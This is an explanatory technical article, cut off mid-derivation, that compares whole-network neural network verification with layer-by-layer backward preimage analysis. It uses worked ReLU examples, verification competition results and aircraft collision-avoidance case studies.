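# Analysing a neural network layer by layer with backward preimages, compared with whole-network verification

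## Layers, preimages and what a verifier is asked

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the part of computer science that proves mathematical statements about programs. These statements cover infinitely many inputs, so no finite number of tests can prove them. For example, an engineer may want to know that a classifier gives the same label to every slightly altered copy of a photograph, or that a collision-avoidance network never advises a pilot to hold course when a nearby aircraft is on a collision course.

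Most tools perform monolithic verification: they take the whole network and one claim, and return a proof, an input that violates the claim, or no answer within the time limit. Another approach is to choose a set of outputs, such as every output that means "turn left", and compute its preimage, the set of all inputs that lead to those outputs. Because a network is a chain of layers, this computation can run backwards one layer at a time. It then also gives, for each layer, the set of hidden activations (the numbers one layer passes to the next) that lead to the chosen outputs. Dathathri, Gao and Murray argued for this modular analysis in *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation* (2019), while acknowledging that it is in principle harder than direct constraint solving because it has to represent high-dimensional shapes.

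### A network as a chain of maps

A feed-forward network with $k$ layers is a composition of functions:

$$f = \ell_k \circ \cdots \circ \ell_1, \qquad \ell_i(z) = \alpha_i(W_i z + b_i).$$

Each layer first applies an affine map, multiplying its input vector by a weight matrix $W_i$ and adding a constant vector $b_i$. It then applies an activation function $\alpha_i$ to each coordinate separately. Here that function is the ReLU, $\max(0, x)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The last layer usually has no ReLU. Matoba and Fleuret, in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, point out that this format also covers convolution and average pooling, which are linear, and max pooling, which one can rewrite with linear maps and ReLUs. They also note that a final softmax can be dropped if only the winning class matters,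 since it never changes which score is highest.

A network small enough to work through by hand comes from Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, two outputs and no constants:

$$p = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

$$v_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5p - 0.2q), \qquad v_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.5p + 0.1q)$$

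$$y_1 = v_1 - v_2, \qquad y_2 = v_2 - v_1$$

The network outputs a score for each of two classes and predicts the class with the higher score. At the input $(1, -1)$, the first hidden layer gives $p = 2$ and $q = 0$. The second gives $v_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1) = 1$ and $v_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$, so the output is $(1, -1)$ and the network predicts class 1. At $(0, 1)$, the hidden layers give $p = 0$, $q = 1$, $v_1 = 0$ and $v_2 = 0.1$, so the output is $(-0.1, 0.1)$ and the network predicts class 2.

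### Images, preimages, polyhedra and patterns

The image of a set $X$ under a function $f$ is the set of outputs $f$ produces from $X$, written $f(X) = \{f(x) : x \in X\}$. The preimage of a set $Y$ is the set of all inputs that $f$ maps into $Y$, written $f^{-1}(Y) = \{x : f(x) \in Y\}$. The preimage is defined even when $f$ has no inverse. For a single ReLU on the real line, the image of the interval $[-2, 3]$ is $[0, 3]$. The preimage of $[1, 2]$ is $[1, 2]$, and the preimage of the single point $0$ is the half-line $(-\infty, 0]$. The preimage of $[-2, -1]$ is empty because a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

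The preimage of a set's image can be larger than the original set. For example, the ReLU maps $[-2, 3]$ to $[0, 3]$, but the preimage of $[0, 3]$ is $(-\infty, 3]$, because the ReLU maps every negative input to zero, including those below $-2$. In general $X \subseteq f^{-1}(f(X))$, and Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, note that the inclusion is usually strict.

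A polyhedron is a set defined by finitely many linear inequalities, and a polytope is a bounded polyhedron, such as the unit square. Matoba and Fleuret, however, use "polytope" for both bounded and unbounded sets. Forets and Schilling give an example of an unbounded polyhedron. The affine map $-0.46x_1 + 0.32x_2 + 2$ takes values in $[2, 3]$ exactly when $0 \le -0.46x_1 + 0.32x_2 \le 1$, and these two inequalities define an infinite strip in the plane.

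An activation pattern records which ReLUs are on (output above zero) and which are off (output zero). Fixing the pattern for every neuron makes the network an affine map, because each ReLU then either copies its input or outputs zero. At $(1, -1)$, the small network has $p$ and $v_1$ on and $q$ and $v_2$ off. The inputs that share this pattern form the wedge where $x_1 - x_2 > 0$ and $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, and the output there is $(0.5(x_1 - x_2),\ -0.5(x_1 - x_2))$. Gopinath and colleagues compare patterns to paths through a program, where each "if" goes one way or the other. Four neurons could have sixteen patterns, but only six occur in this network because the neurons in the second layer depend on those in the first.

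### The query and how a solver answers it

A verification query consists of a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of forbidden outputs $Y$. The verifier must decide whether $f(x)$ is in $Y$ for any $x$ in $X$. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) expresses the same query as a precondition and a postcondition, where every input that satisfies the precondition must give an output that satisfies the postcondition. $Y$ is then the set of outputs that violate the postcondition. For the robustness of an image classifier, $X$ is a small box around one picture and $Y$ is the set of outputs in which a class other than that picture's scores highest.

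The field's annual competition also uses this form. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes each task as a network, a specification and a time limit. The specification defines what counts as a counterexample, so the property holds when nothing satisfies the specification. A correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns none and a wrong answer loses 150.

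A monolithic solver encodes the whole network as constraints. The affine parts are linear equations, and each ReLU $y = \max(0, x)$ becomes a choice between two linear cases, $x \le 0$ with $y = 0$ or $x \ge 0$ with $y = x$. Trying every combination for $n$ ReLUs means solving up to $2^n$ linear problems. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) extended the simplex method of linear programming so that a ReLU could stay undecided for as long as possible, and found that the search could ignore many ReLUs. Their networks, prototypes for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, had 300 ReLUs each, an order of magnitude more than earlier work had handled. Later solvers mostly use branch and bound. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes several earlier methods as special cases of this framework. A branch-and-bound solver computes a guaranteed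 lower bound on the margin by which outputs stay out of $Y$. A positive bound over all of $X$ proves that no input in $X$ gives an output in $Y$. If the bound is not positive and the solver has found no counterexample, it splits the problem, either by cutting $X$ into smaller sets or by fixing one neuron as on or off, and bounds each part again. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines this scheme with fast bound computations on graphics processors.

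The small network shows why splitting helps. Let $X$ be the box $1 \le x_1 \le 2$, $-2 \le x_2 \le 0.25$, and let $Y$ be the outputs with $y_2 \ge y_1$, where class 1 fails to win. Since $y_1 - y_2 = 2(v_1 - v_2)$, a proof needs $v_1 > v_2$ on all of $X$. Plain interval arithmetic gives $0.75 \le p \le 4$ and $0 \le q \le 2.25$. The input to $v_2$ is therefore at most $-0.375 + 0.225 = -0.15$, so $v_2$ is off everywhere. But the lower bound on the input to $v_1$ is $0.375 - 0.45 = -0.075$, which does not rule out $v_1 = 0$ and a tie. This bound is loose because it pairs the smallest $p$ with the largest $q$, and no single input has both. Splitting on $q$ gives two cases. If $q$ is on, it equals $x_1 + x_2$, so the input to $v_1$ simplifies to $0.3x_1 - 0.7x_2$, whose minimum on the box is $0.125$. If $q$ is off, the input to $v_1$ is $0.5(x_1 - x_2)$, which is at least $0.375$. The input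 is positive in both cases, so class 1 wins on the whole box.

Here one split on a neuron was enough. Splitting the input box would also have worked in two dimensions, but *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes input splitting as inefficient when there are many inputs, and reports that neuron splitting is far more efficient there. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) also states that neuron splitting is guaranteed to give an answer once the solver has split every unstable ReLU, meaning every ReLU whose input can take either sign on $X$.

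A verifier can take a very long time to finish. Katz and colleagues claimed that verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning that a proposed solution is easy to check but the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with that property. No known method solves such problems in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, saw no reason to doubt the claim but found gaps in both halves of the proof. The easy half relied on guessing an input, running the network and checking the output. Inputs are vectors of real numbers, however, and the proof gave no reason why one with a short description should exist. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the activation pattern, which specifies which ReLUs are active. Fixing the pattern leaves a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. For the hard half, they repaired the translation of logical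 formulas into networks, which had trouble making real-valued activations behave as true and false.

They also show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs and their combinations. They further show that the problem is already NP-hard with one hidden layer and a single output. Splitting a deep network into single layers can therefore reduce the exponent, but wide layers remain hard in the worst case.

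All of this treats the network as a function on real numbers, but the program that runs it rounds the numbers it computes. The difference can matter in practice. Ladner and colleagues describe new competition rules for counterexamples so close to the boundary of $Y$ that rounding determines which side they fall on.

### Four tasks

The query above is one of several tasks that use the same ingredients. Matoba and Fleuret distinguish four, shown here with a single ReLU as the function.

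| Task | Given | Result | Example with $f = \mathrm{ReLU}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | $X$ and $Y$ | one bit: is $f^{-1}(Y) \cap X$ empty? | $X = [-2, 3]$, $Y = [4, 5]$: yes |
| Reachability | $X$ | the image $f(X)$ | $X = [-2, 3]$: $[0, 3]$ |
| Inversion | one output $y$ | the preimage $f^{-1}(\{y\})$ | $y = 0$: $(-\infty, 0]$ |
| Preimage | $Y$ | the preimage $f^{-1}(Y)$ | $Y = [-1, 2]$: $(-\infty, 2]$ |

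Terminology varies across the literature; Sälzer and Lange call the yes-or-no query "reachability". The bit in the first row records whether some $x$ in $X$ has $f(x)$ in $Y$, which is equivalent to $f^{-1}(Y) \cap X$ being non-empty and to $f(X) \cap Y$ being non-empty. The image of $X$ is therefore enough to answer the query for any $Y$, and the preimage of $Y$ is enough to answer it for any $X$. Inversion, the special case of a preimage in which $Y$ has one member, is seldom enough in engineering, because an output such as "turn left" is a region of output space rather than a single vector.

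### Two identities

Layer-by-layer computation rests on the fact that the preimage of a composition is the composition of the preimages in reverse order. For functions $f$ and $g$ with $g$ applied second,

$$(g \circ f)^{-1}(Y) = \{x : g(f(x)) \in Y\} = \{x : f(x) \in g^{-1}(Y)\} = f^{-1}(g^{-1}(Y)).$$

This holds even if the layers are not invertible. Repeating it for $k$ layers gives $f^{-1}(Y) = \ell_1^{-1}(\cdots \ell_k^{-1}(Y))$, and stopping partway gives the set of hidden activations at that layer that the later layers map into $Y$.

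The preimage of a union is the union of the preimages:

$$x \in f^{-1}(Y_1 \cup Y_2) \iff f(x) \in Y_1 \text{ or } f(x) \in Y_2 \iff x \in f^{-1}(Y_1) \cup f^{-1}(Y_2).$$

The preimage of one polyhedron under a ReLU layer may be a union of several polyhedra. Because the preimage of a union is the union of the preimages, an algorithm can trace each piece back through the earlier layers separately and combine the results at the end. Preimages also preserve intersections, because a point maps into both sets exactly when it lies in both preimages. Images may not preserve them. For example, ReLU maps both $\{-1\}$ and $\{-2\}$ to $\{0\}$, so the images overlap even though the sets are disjoint.

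### Sets that are too large or too small on purpose

An exact preimage can consist of exponentially many pieces, so in practice people often settle for a simpler set. An over-approximation $O$ is a set proved to contain the true preimage, and an under-approximation $U$ is a set proved to lie inside it:

$$U \subseteq f^{-1}(Y) \subseteq O.$$

Dathathri and colleagues use the over-approximation $O$ and the under-approximation $U$ for opposite purposes. If $X$ and $O$ have no point in common, no input in $X$ lands in $Y$, which proves safety when $Y$ is forbidden. If $X$ lies entirely inside $U$, every input in $X$ lands in $Y$, which proves the property when $Y$ is the desired behaviour. Suppose the true preimage is $[1, 2]$, with $O = [0, 3]$ and $U = [1.2, 1.8]$. The interval $X = [4, 5]$ misses $O$, so none of its inputs land in $Y$. The same is true of $[2.5, 2.8]$, but $O$ alone cannot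 prove it because the interval lies inside $O$. When $Y$ is forbidden, any point that $X$ shares with $U$ is a counterexample, since every point of $U$ lands in $Y$, but a point that $X$ shares only with $O$ might not be.

With two classes and no ties, the complement of an over-approximation for one class is an under-approximation for the other. If a set contains every input classified as "left", every input outside it must be classified as "right". Dathathri and colleagues use this for a controller that balances a pole on a cart. Each exact backward step also preserves the direction of the error. If $A \subseteq B$, then $f^{-1}(A) \subseteq f^{-1}(B)$, so the exact preimage of an over-approximation is still an over-approximation.

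### Conditions between pieces of code

Proving something about a long computation through its intermediate states is a much older idea than neural network verification. Dathathri and colleagues trace it to the computer scientist Tony Hoare, whose 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* set out axioms and rules of inference for proofs about programs. Hoare's basic statement consists of a precondition, a piece of code and a postcondition, and means that if the precondition is true before the code runs, the postcondition is true afterwards. To prove such a statement about two pieces of code in sequence, one looks for a condition that can serve as both the postcondition of the first piece and the precondition of the second.

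Suppose a program adds 1 to $x$ and then sets $y$ to twice $x$, and $y$ must end up above 10. Working backwards, we find that $x$ must be above 5 before the second instruction and above 4 before the first. Someone checking the second instruction needs only the condition $x > 5$, not how $x$ was computed. Each condition is a weakest precondition, meaning that it guarantees the required result and excludes no value of $x$ that would have worked. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) applies the same terms to networks, where the preimage of an output set is its weakest precondition and the image of an input set is its strongest postcondition.

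In a network, the layers take the place of the instructions, and the condition between them is a set of hidden activations. We can split the earlier proof about the box this way by placing the condition $v_1 > v_2$ after the second hidden layer. The first half of the proof shows that every input in the box leads to activations with $v_1 > v_2$. The second half shows that $v_1 > v_2$ implies $y_1 > y_2$. This second half doesn't depend on the box, so it can be reused for any other box.

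## Choosing between one whole-network query and a modular analysis

Splitting the proof at the second hidden layer showed that the network predicts class 1 everywhere on the box, as the whole-network proof did. The split therefore had no benefit for this one box and property. It becomes useful when someone has many questions about the same network, or needs a set as the answer rather than a yes or no.

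### The argument for taking a network apart

In 2019, when much of the work on verification went into faster solvers for whole networks, Dathathri and colleagues argued for analysing networks piece by piece, a standard practice for programs that goes back to Hoare. They expected this to often give more information than a single check of the whole network and to make complex properties tractable. An analyst working backwards carries preimages from layer to layer, and so must be able to store them and compute with them. This makes the method harder in principle than constraint solving, because high-dimensional shapes often have no description of polynomial size.

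A modular analysis is harder in principle because it has to store the preimage sets, but it is also more tractable because each proof is smaller. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs in six layers of 50, so a whole-network proof involves up to $2^{300}$ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, or about $10^{90}$. Six proofs about one layer each involve up to $6 \times 2^{50}$ in total, or about $7 \times 10^{15}$. That is still far too many to enumerate, but a much better starting point for a solver that skips most cases.

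The saving exists only if the set between two layers has a short description. If that set is a union of a million polyhedra, each one needs separate analysis at the next layer and the exponential growth returns. Dathathri and colleagues therefore replace the exact sets with simple over- and under-approximations. They expect these to be accurate enough because the concepts networks learn are often simple, and they cite Ba and Caruana's 2014 paper *Do Deep Nets Really Need to Be Deep?* in support. This support is fairly weak, because Ba and Caruana showed that shallow networks can imitate deep ones, but a shallow network can still have a very complicated decision boundary.

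Dathathri and colleagues themselves recommend direct verification for an engineer who only wants to check a few simple robustness or reachability properties, because it avoids manipulating complex symbolic sets. The case for modular analysis therefore depends on what else the engineer can do with those sets.

### What the sets add

The most obvious advantage of a preimage is that it can answer questions that aren't yes-or-no. For example, Dathathri and colleagues ask what makes their pole-balancing controller move the cart left. A solver can determine whether any state in a given region leads to "left", but the user has to supply the region. The preimage of "left" is the set of all states that lead to it, which answers the question directly.

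A backward computation also gives a condition at every hidden layer. In the small network from the previous section, these are the conditions under which class 1 wins:

| Place in the network | Class 1 wins exactly when |
|---|---|
| Outputs | $y_1 > y_2$ |
| Second hidden layer | $v_1 > v_2$ |
| First hidden layer | $p > 0.4q$ |
| Inputs | $x_1 > x_2$ if $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$; $3x_1 > 7x_2$ otherwise |

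The third row follows because $v_1 > v_2$ requires $v_1$ to be on, which means $0.5p - 0.2q > 0$, or $p > 0.4q$. This condition is also sufficient, because $p$ and $q$ are ReLU outputs and can't be negative, so $v_2$ is off whenever it holds. The class the rest of the network chooses therefore depends only on whether $p > 0.4q$.

The hidden conditions have another useful feature. Write $P_i$ for the set of inputs to layer $i$ that lead to the chosen outputs $Y$. Then

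$$P_{k+1} = Y, \qquad P_i = \{z : \ell_i(z) \in P_{i+1}\}.$$

$P_i$ depends only on layer $i$ and the layers after it, so it stays valid if an engineer replaces earlier layers. Suppose a new first layer computes $p = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1.5x_2)$ and leaves $q$ as it was. The condition $p > 0.4q$ still decides the class, so only the first layer needs a new check. On the box $1 \le x_1 \le 2$, $-2 \le x_2 \le 0.25$, the condition with $q$ on becomes $0.6x_1 - 1.9x_2 > 0$, and the left side is at least $0.125$. With $q$ off, the condition is $p > 0$, which also holds. Class 1 therefore still wins on the whole box.

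Hidden preimages are worth keeping when the later layers stay fixed, for example when several sensor front ends feed the same controller. Ordinary retraining changes every layer, and fine-tuning commonly freezes the early layers and retrains the later ones, so either one invalidates every stored preimage. If the early layers are frozen, the image of the input set under them can be reused instead.

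Once the preimage of an output has been computed, it can also be used to answer later questions about that output by comparing sets. These comparisons require computation too, and the amount depends on how many pieces the preimage has. Matoba and Fleuret point out that a single verification returns so little information that higher-level questions usually require many verifications, and they cite the 45 tests that Katz and colleagues ran on the collision-avoidance networks.

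Sometimes nobody knows in advance which property to check. In the doctoral thesis *Safe Deep Neural Networks*, Matoba (2024) argues that knowing which inputs lead to a class can help people recognise unsafe behaviour even if they could not define safety beforehand. Matoba and Fleuret's earlier paper describes a highly accurate collision-avoidance network that had small islands where it advised a strong right turn, surrounded by a region where it advised a weak one. A pilot could be told to turn hard, then to ease off, then to turn hard again while the danger was steadily receding. Probably nobody would have written a test for this, but it is easy to see on a map of the advisories. That map came from evaluating the network on a fine grid, so finding these islands did not require an exact preimage, but an exact preimage would also include any islands small enough to fall between the grid points.

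### Cutting around a network or through it

Engineers also decompose larger systems that contain a network, which is easily confused with decomposing the network itself. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) uses assume-guarantee reasoning. To prove a property $P$ of a system with components $M_1$ and $M_2$, one proves that $M_1$ satisfies $P$ whenever an assumption $A$ holds, and that $M_2$ always makes $A$ true. For instance, $M_1$ might be a braking system, $M_2$ a network that detects obstacles, and $A$ the condition that the network never misses an obstacle within 50 metres. The main difficulty is finding an $A$ that is weak enough for $M_2$ to guarantee but strong enough to ensure that $M_1$ satisfies $P$.

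Safety proofs for systems that contain a neural network usually treat the network as a single unit. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes Vehicle, a language for stating what a network must do. Vehicle turns one statement into queries for Marabou, a neural network solver, and into code for Agda, a proof assistant in which the engineer proves the rest of the system safe. The overall proof is modular, but the part about the network relies on whole-network queries.

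A layer-by-layer analysis applies the same rule inside the network, with the early layers as $M_2$ and the later layers as $M_1$. The preimage $P_i$ solves the problem of finding $A$ because it is the weakest assumption that works, though it may be too complicated to write down.

### What the sets cost

Both approaches have the same exponential worst case. If layer $i$ has $n_i$ ReLUs, a whole-network solver may have to consider up to $2^{\sum_i n_i}$ activation patterns. A backward step through layer $i$ can split one polyhedron into $2^{n_i}$, and each of these goes back through the earlier layers, so the total can also reach $2^{\sum_i n_i}$. Matoba and Fleuret note that practicality depends on how many of these patterns can occur.

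The two tasks have equal worst cases, but they are not equally hard in practice. A solver can stop at the first counterexample, and its bounds can rule out many patterns at once. It also works on a limited input set $X$, and when $X$ is a small box around one image, many ReLUs keep the same sign throughout and need no splitting. A method that computes the full preimage has to keep every piece of the entire input space that leads to $Y$. Restricting the preimage to a region reduces this disadvantage, but the result then applies only to that region.

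There is also a form of waste specific to working backwards. A backward step treats every vector of activations as possible, including vectors that the earlier layers never produce. In the small network, the set $v_1 > v_2$ contains the point $(2, 1)$, but no input turns both $v_1$ and $v_2$ on. Pulling the set back through the second layer gives two pieces, one for each pattern in which $v_1$ is on:

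$$\{p > 0.4q,\ p \ge 0.2q\} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \{0.3q < p < 0.2q\}.$$

Every point in the piece on the right, such as $(-1, -4)$, has a negative $q$. But $q$ is the output of a ReLU, so the whole piece describes activations that never occur. Here, adding the constraints $p \ge 0$ and $q \ge 0$ easily removes it. In a deep network, the reachable activations may fill only a small, oddly shaped part of the non-negative region, and most of the method's computation can go towards activations outside that part.

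One remedy is to compute bounds forwards from the inputs first and discard the part of the set outside them. This makes the set smaller, but the bounds depend on the early layers and the chosen input region, so the trimmed set is no longer valid after the early layers change. Being able to reuse the set after such a change was one of the reasons for computing it.

### Five preimages or a grid of queries: collision avoidance

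The clearest comparison of the two approaches comes from aircraft collision avoidance. The original system used dynamic programming to compute the best action for every state, but evaluating the result was too demanding for certified avionics hardware, so engineers replaced it with small networks. The version that Matoba and Fleuret study takes as input the two horizontal distances $x$ and $y$ to the other aircraft and the angle $\psi$ between the aircraft. It outputs one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right or strong right.

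A single query can check what the network advises in one region. The question that matters more is whether a near-collision can occur if the pilot keeps following the advice. Julian and Kochenderfer addressed this in 2019 by dividing the state space into cells. Starting from the states where the two aircraft are furthest apart, their method repeats two operations:

1. For each cell reached so far, a verifier determines which of the five advisories the network could give somewhere in the cell.
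2. For each possible advisory, the method adds every cell the aircraft could move to next, under worst-case assumptions about the other aircraft and about randomness in the motion.

The procedure stops when it finds no new states, reaches an unsafe state, or hits the time limit. If it never reaches an unsafe state, the policy is safe.

The method is weak in cells that straddle a boundary between two advisories. Each state in such a cell gets one advisory, but the method has to apply both to the whole cell. It therefore marks some unreachable states as reachable, and the error can grow from step to step. Matoba and Fleuret estimated how many cells have this problem by dividing each of the three dimensions into $g$ parts and comparing the network's predictions at the eight corners of each cell. The first and third columns here are theirs, and the others are calculated from them.

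| Grid size $g$ | Cells, $g^3$ | Cells with differing corners | Number of such cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 64,000 | 5.1% | about 3,300 |
| 80 | 512,000 | 2.5% | about 13,000 |
| 120 | 1,728,000 | 1.7% | about 29,000 |
| 160 | 4,096,000 | 1.3% | about 52,000 |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 1.0% | about 80,000 |

These percentages are lower bounds, because a boundary can pass through a cell without separating any of its corners. The fraction is close to $2/g$ in every row. Increasing $g$ from 40 to 200 multiplies the number of cells by 125 but reduces the fraction only fivefold. If the trend continued, reaching 0.1% would require about 2,000 parts per dimension, or eight billion cells. Julian and Kochenderfer used an uneven grid, which uses cells more efficiently, and obtained a usable result, but they could not rule out near-collisions under some realistic settings.

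Matoba and Fleuret propose computing the preimage of each advisory once. Call the preimage of advisory $i$ $\Xi_i$, the set of all states in which its score is at least as high as the other four. Let $R_t$ be the states reachable after $t$ steps, and $\Psi(i, S)$ the states reachable in one step from a set $S$ under advisory $i$. Then

$$R_t = \bigcup_{i=1}^{5} \Psi(i,\ \Xi_i \cap R_{t-1}).$$

The intersection splits the reachable set exactly along the decision boundary, so each part moves only under the advice the network gives for its states. Any remaining conservatism comes from $\Psi$, which must cover everything the other aircraft might do.

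Let $|C|$ be the number of grid cells, $V$ the cost of one verification, $P$ the cost of one preimage and $n$ the number of advisories. Matoba and Fleuret give the two costs as

$$\text{grid: } |C| \cdot V \cdot n \qquad\qquad \text{preimages: } P \cdot n.$$

The preimage method takes less computation whenever $P < |C| \cdot V$. On the coarsest grid in the table, with every cell reachable, one preimage could take as much computation as 64,000 verifications before the grid became the better choice. Matoba and Fleuret believe that $P$ is roughly equal to $V$, because each nonlinear layer generates up to $2^{n_i}$ sets to pull back, which matches the number of cases a verifier may have to check. They present this as a conjecture they were still formalizing, and they acknowledge that their method could be slower if $P$ turned out to be much larger than $V$. Matoba's thesis returns to the collision-avoidance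 system and includes clock times for problems of different sizes. These timings show how one implementation scales, but they could not by themselves prove a bound for all networks.

The formulas may overstate the advantage of backward preimages. The symbol $V$ covers checks on single cells, which are tiny regions where most ReLUs never change sign, so these checks should be much faster than the worst case. This does not apply to a preimage over the whole state space. The cell checks are also independent and can run in parallel. At a hundredth of a second each, five checks on each of eight million cells would take about four and a half days on one machine, and the results could be stored and reused at every time step. The formulas also treat the intersections as fast. But each step intersects the pieces of $R_{t-1}$ with the pieces of $\Xi_i$, so the number of pieces could grow a great deal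 over the 40 or so steps of an encounter, whereas a grid never contains more than $|C|$ cells.

The demonstration was also small. Matoba and Fleuret plotted the five preimages for a 16-neuron network with about 96% accuracy, holding the angle fixed so that only two inputs varied, and reported no running times. Julian and Kochenderfer's network had five layers of 25 neurons. Part of the difference in size comes from better training. Matoba and Fleuret trained directly on the best advisory and used the problem's left-right symmetry, which gave them above 97% accuracy from a single layer of 24 neurons. Shrinking a network may do more for exact analysis than a better algorithm.

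Matoba's thesis uses the term "engineering DNNs" for the networks this approach is meant for. They consist of linear and ReLU operations and map a few physical quantities, such as angles and speeds, to a few outputs. This definition excludes attention, the central operation in transformers. If the input space is divided into a grid, the number of inputs matters even more than the type of layer. The older ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so dividing each input's range into 40 parts already produces about 100 million cells.

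### What whole-network verifiers can do now

Whole-network verification has become much stronger since 2019. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported on eight teams and 25 benchmarks. A year later, Ladner and colleagues listed 13 tools and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 queries in total. The tools ran on rented cloud machines, most with a single graphics card. The table gives the results of the winner, α,β-CROWN, on seven of the benchmarks.

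| Benchmark | Network | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per query | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | fully connected, 300 ReLUs | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | fully connected, residual | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 90 s on average | 12 of 12 |
| Sentence classification | one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 images | residual, 19 or 21 layers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
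| TinyImageNet images | residual, 19 layers | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| ImageNet images | VGG16, convolutional | 138 million | about 150,000 | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-10 images | small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |

The ACAS Xu row shows how much faster verification has become. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries within the time limit, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds for many of them.

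Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a query is. The winner solved every VGG16 query but failed on more than a third of the queries about transformers 2,000 times smaller. The VGG16 queries range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image, so some leave very little room for the output to vary, while the transformer benchmark excludes queries that a basic method can prove. Its transformers are also far from the ones in commercial use, with two or three layers and three attention heads. One tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 transformer properties, but the benchmark would rarely expose a false proof because its designers had removed most cases with counterexamples. ACT also received penalties for ten answers on other benchmarks.

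Some queries remain hard even for ordinary image classifiers. Before the competition, one of its organisers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries about six convolutional networks trained to be easy to certify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, 2,994 queries timed out, including 14% of those about one network.

Whole-network queries can also express more properties than they used to. The competition's new specification format allows properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same network. One new benchmark tests whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that an output moves in a consistent direction as an input grows. Four tools found counterexamples for all 50 of its queries. The controller certificates in the table have to hold across an entire bounded state space, not just close to one data point. The need to check "complex properties" is therefore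 a weaker argument for modular analysis than it was in 2019, at least when someone can write the property down in advance.

Some competition tools already compute sets of inputs during verification. CORA repeatedly encloses the set of unsafe inputs to narrow its search, and solved 184 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries. When a property fails, NNV can use an exact layer-by-layer analysis to construct the complete set of counterexamples. In the previous section's notation, this set is $f^{-1}(Y) \cap X$, the part of the preimage inside the region of interest.

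### Matching the analysis to the question

For most questions, the choice depends on whether the analyst needs a yes-or-no answer or a set, how many more questions they will ask, and how many inputs the network has.

| Question | Suitable analysis | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Can small changes to this image alter its label? | One monolithic query | The answer is one bit, and current tools handle networks with millions of parameters |
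| Does an image classifier pass this test on 10,000 images? | Many monolithic queries | Each query covers a small region, while a preimage would span thousands of dimensions |
| Does a controller meet a short list of written requirements? | Monolithic queries | Few questions, all known in advance |
| Which states make the controller turn left? | Preimage of "left" | The answer is a set |
| Does a small controller behave oddly in a way nobody has specified? | Preimages of all its actions | People can inspect the regions when there are only a few inputs |
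| Can an aircraft that follows the advice reach a near-collision? | Preimages of the advisories for a very small network; a grid of queries for a larger one | The same decision regions serve every time step, but exact preimages may be too costly |
| Which hidden activations guarantee a given output? | Preimage through the later layers only | The early layers do not affect the answer |
| Does a property survive new early layers? | Stored hidden preimage, plus a check of the new layers | The stored set depends only on the later layers |
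| Does a property survive new later layers? | Stored image of the early layers, or a new monolithic query | Every stored preimage is out of date |
| Is a vehicle safe if its network meets a stated requirement? | A system proof split around the network, plus a monolithic query | The rest of the proof needs only the requirement |

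## Pulling an output set back exactly, one layer at a time

The exact method stores a set as a list of polyhedra, and each polyhedron as a list of linear inequalities. To go back one layer, it rewrites those inequalities in terms of the layer's inputs. This doesn't require inverting a weight matrix, so the method also works on layers that lose information.

### Starting from the outputs

The first step is to write the chosen set of outputs as $Cy \le d$, where each row of the matrix $C$ and the matching entry of $d$ give one inequality. For a classifier with $m$ classes, class $i$ wins or ties exactly when the $m-1$ inequalities $y_j - y_i \le 0$ with $j \ne i$ hold, so each of the five collision-avoidance advisories needs four inequalities.

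These inequalities concern the raw scores, so we can drop the softmax. Conditions on the probabilities are harder to handle because, as Matoba and Fleuret point out, linear inequalities on the softmax outputs do not define a polytope in terms of the scores. Two classes are an exception, since class 1 has a probability of at least 0.9 exactly when $y_1 - y_2 \ge \ln 9 \approx 2.2$. With three classes, the same requirement becomes $e^{y_1} \ge 9(e^{y_2} + e^{y_3})$. This inequality defines a set with a curved boundary, so the analyst has to approximate the set or choose a condition on the scores instead.

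### Going back through an affine layer

If $y = Wx + b$ and $y$ must satisfy $Cy \le d$, substitution gives the condition on $x$:

$$C(Wx + b) \le d \iff CWx \le d - Cb.$$

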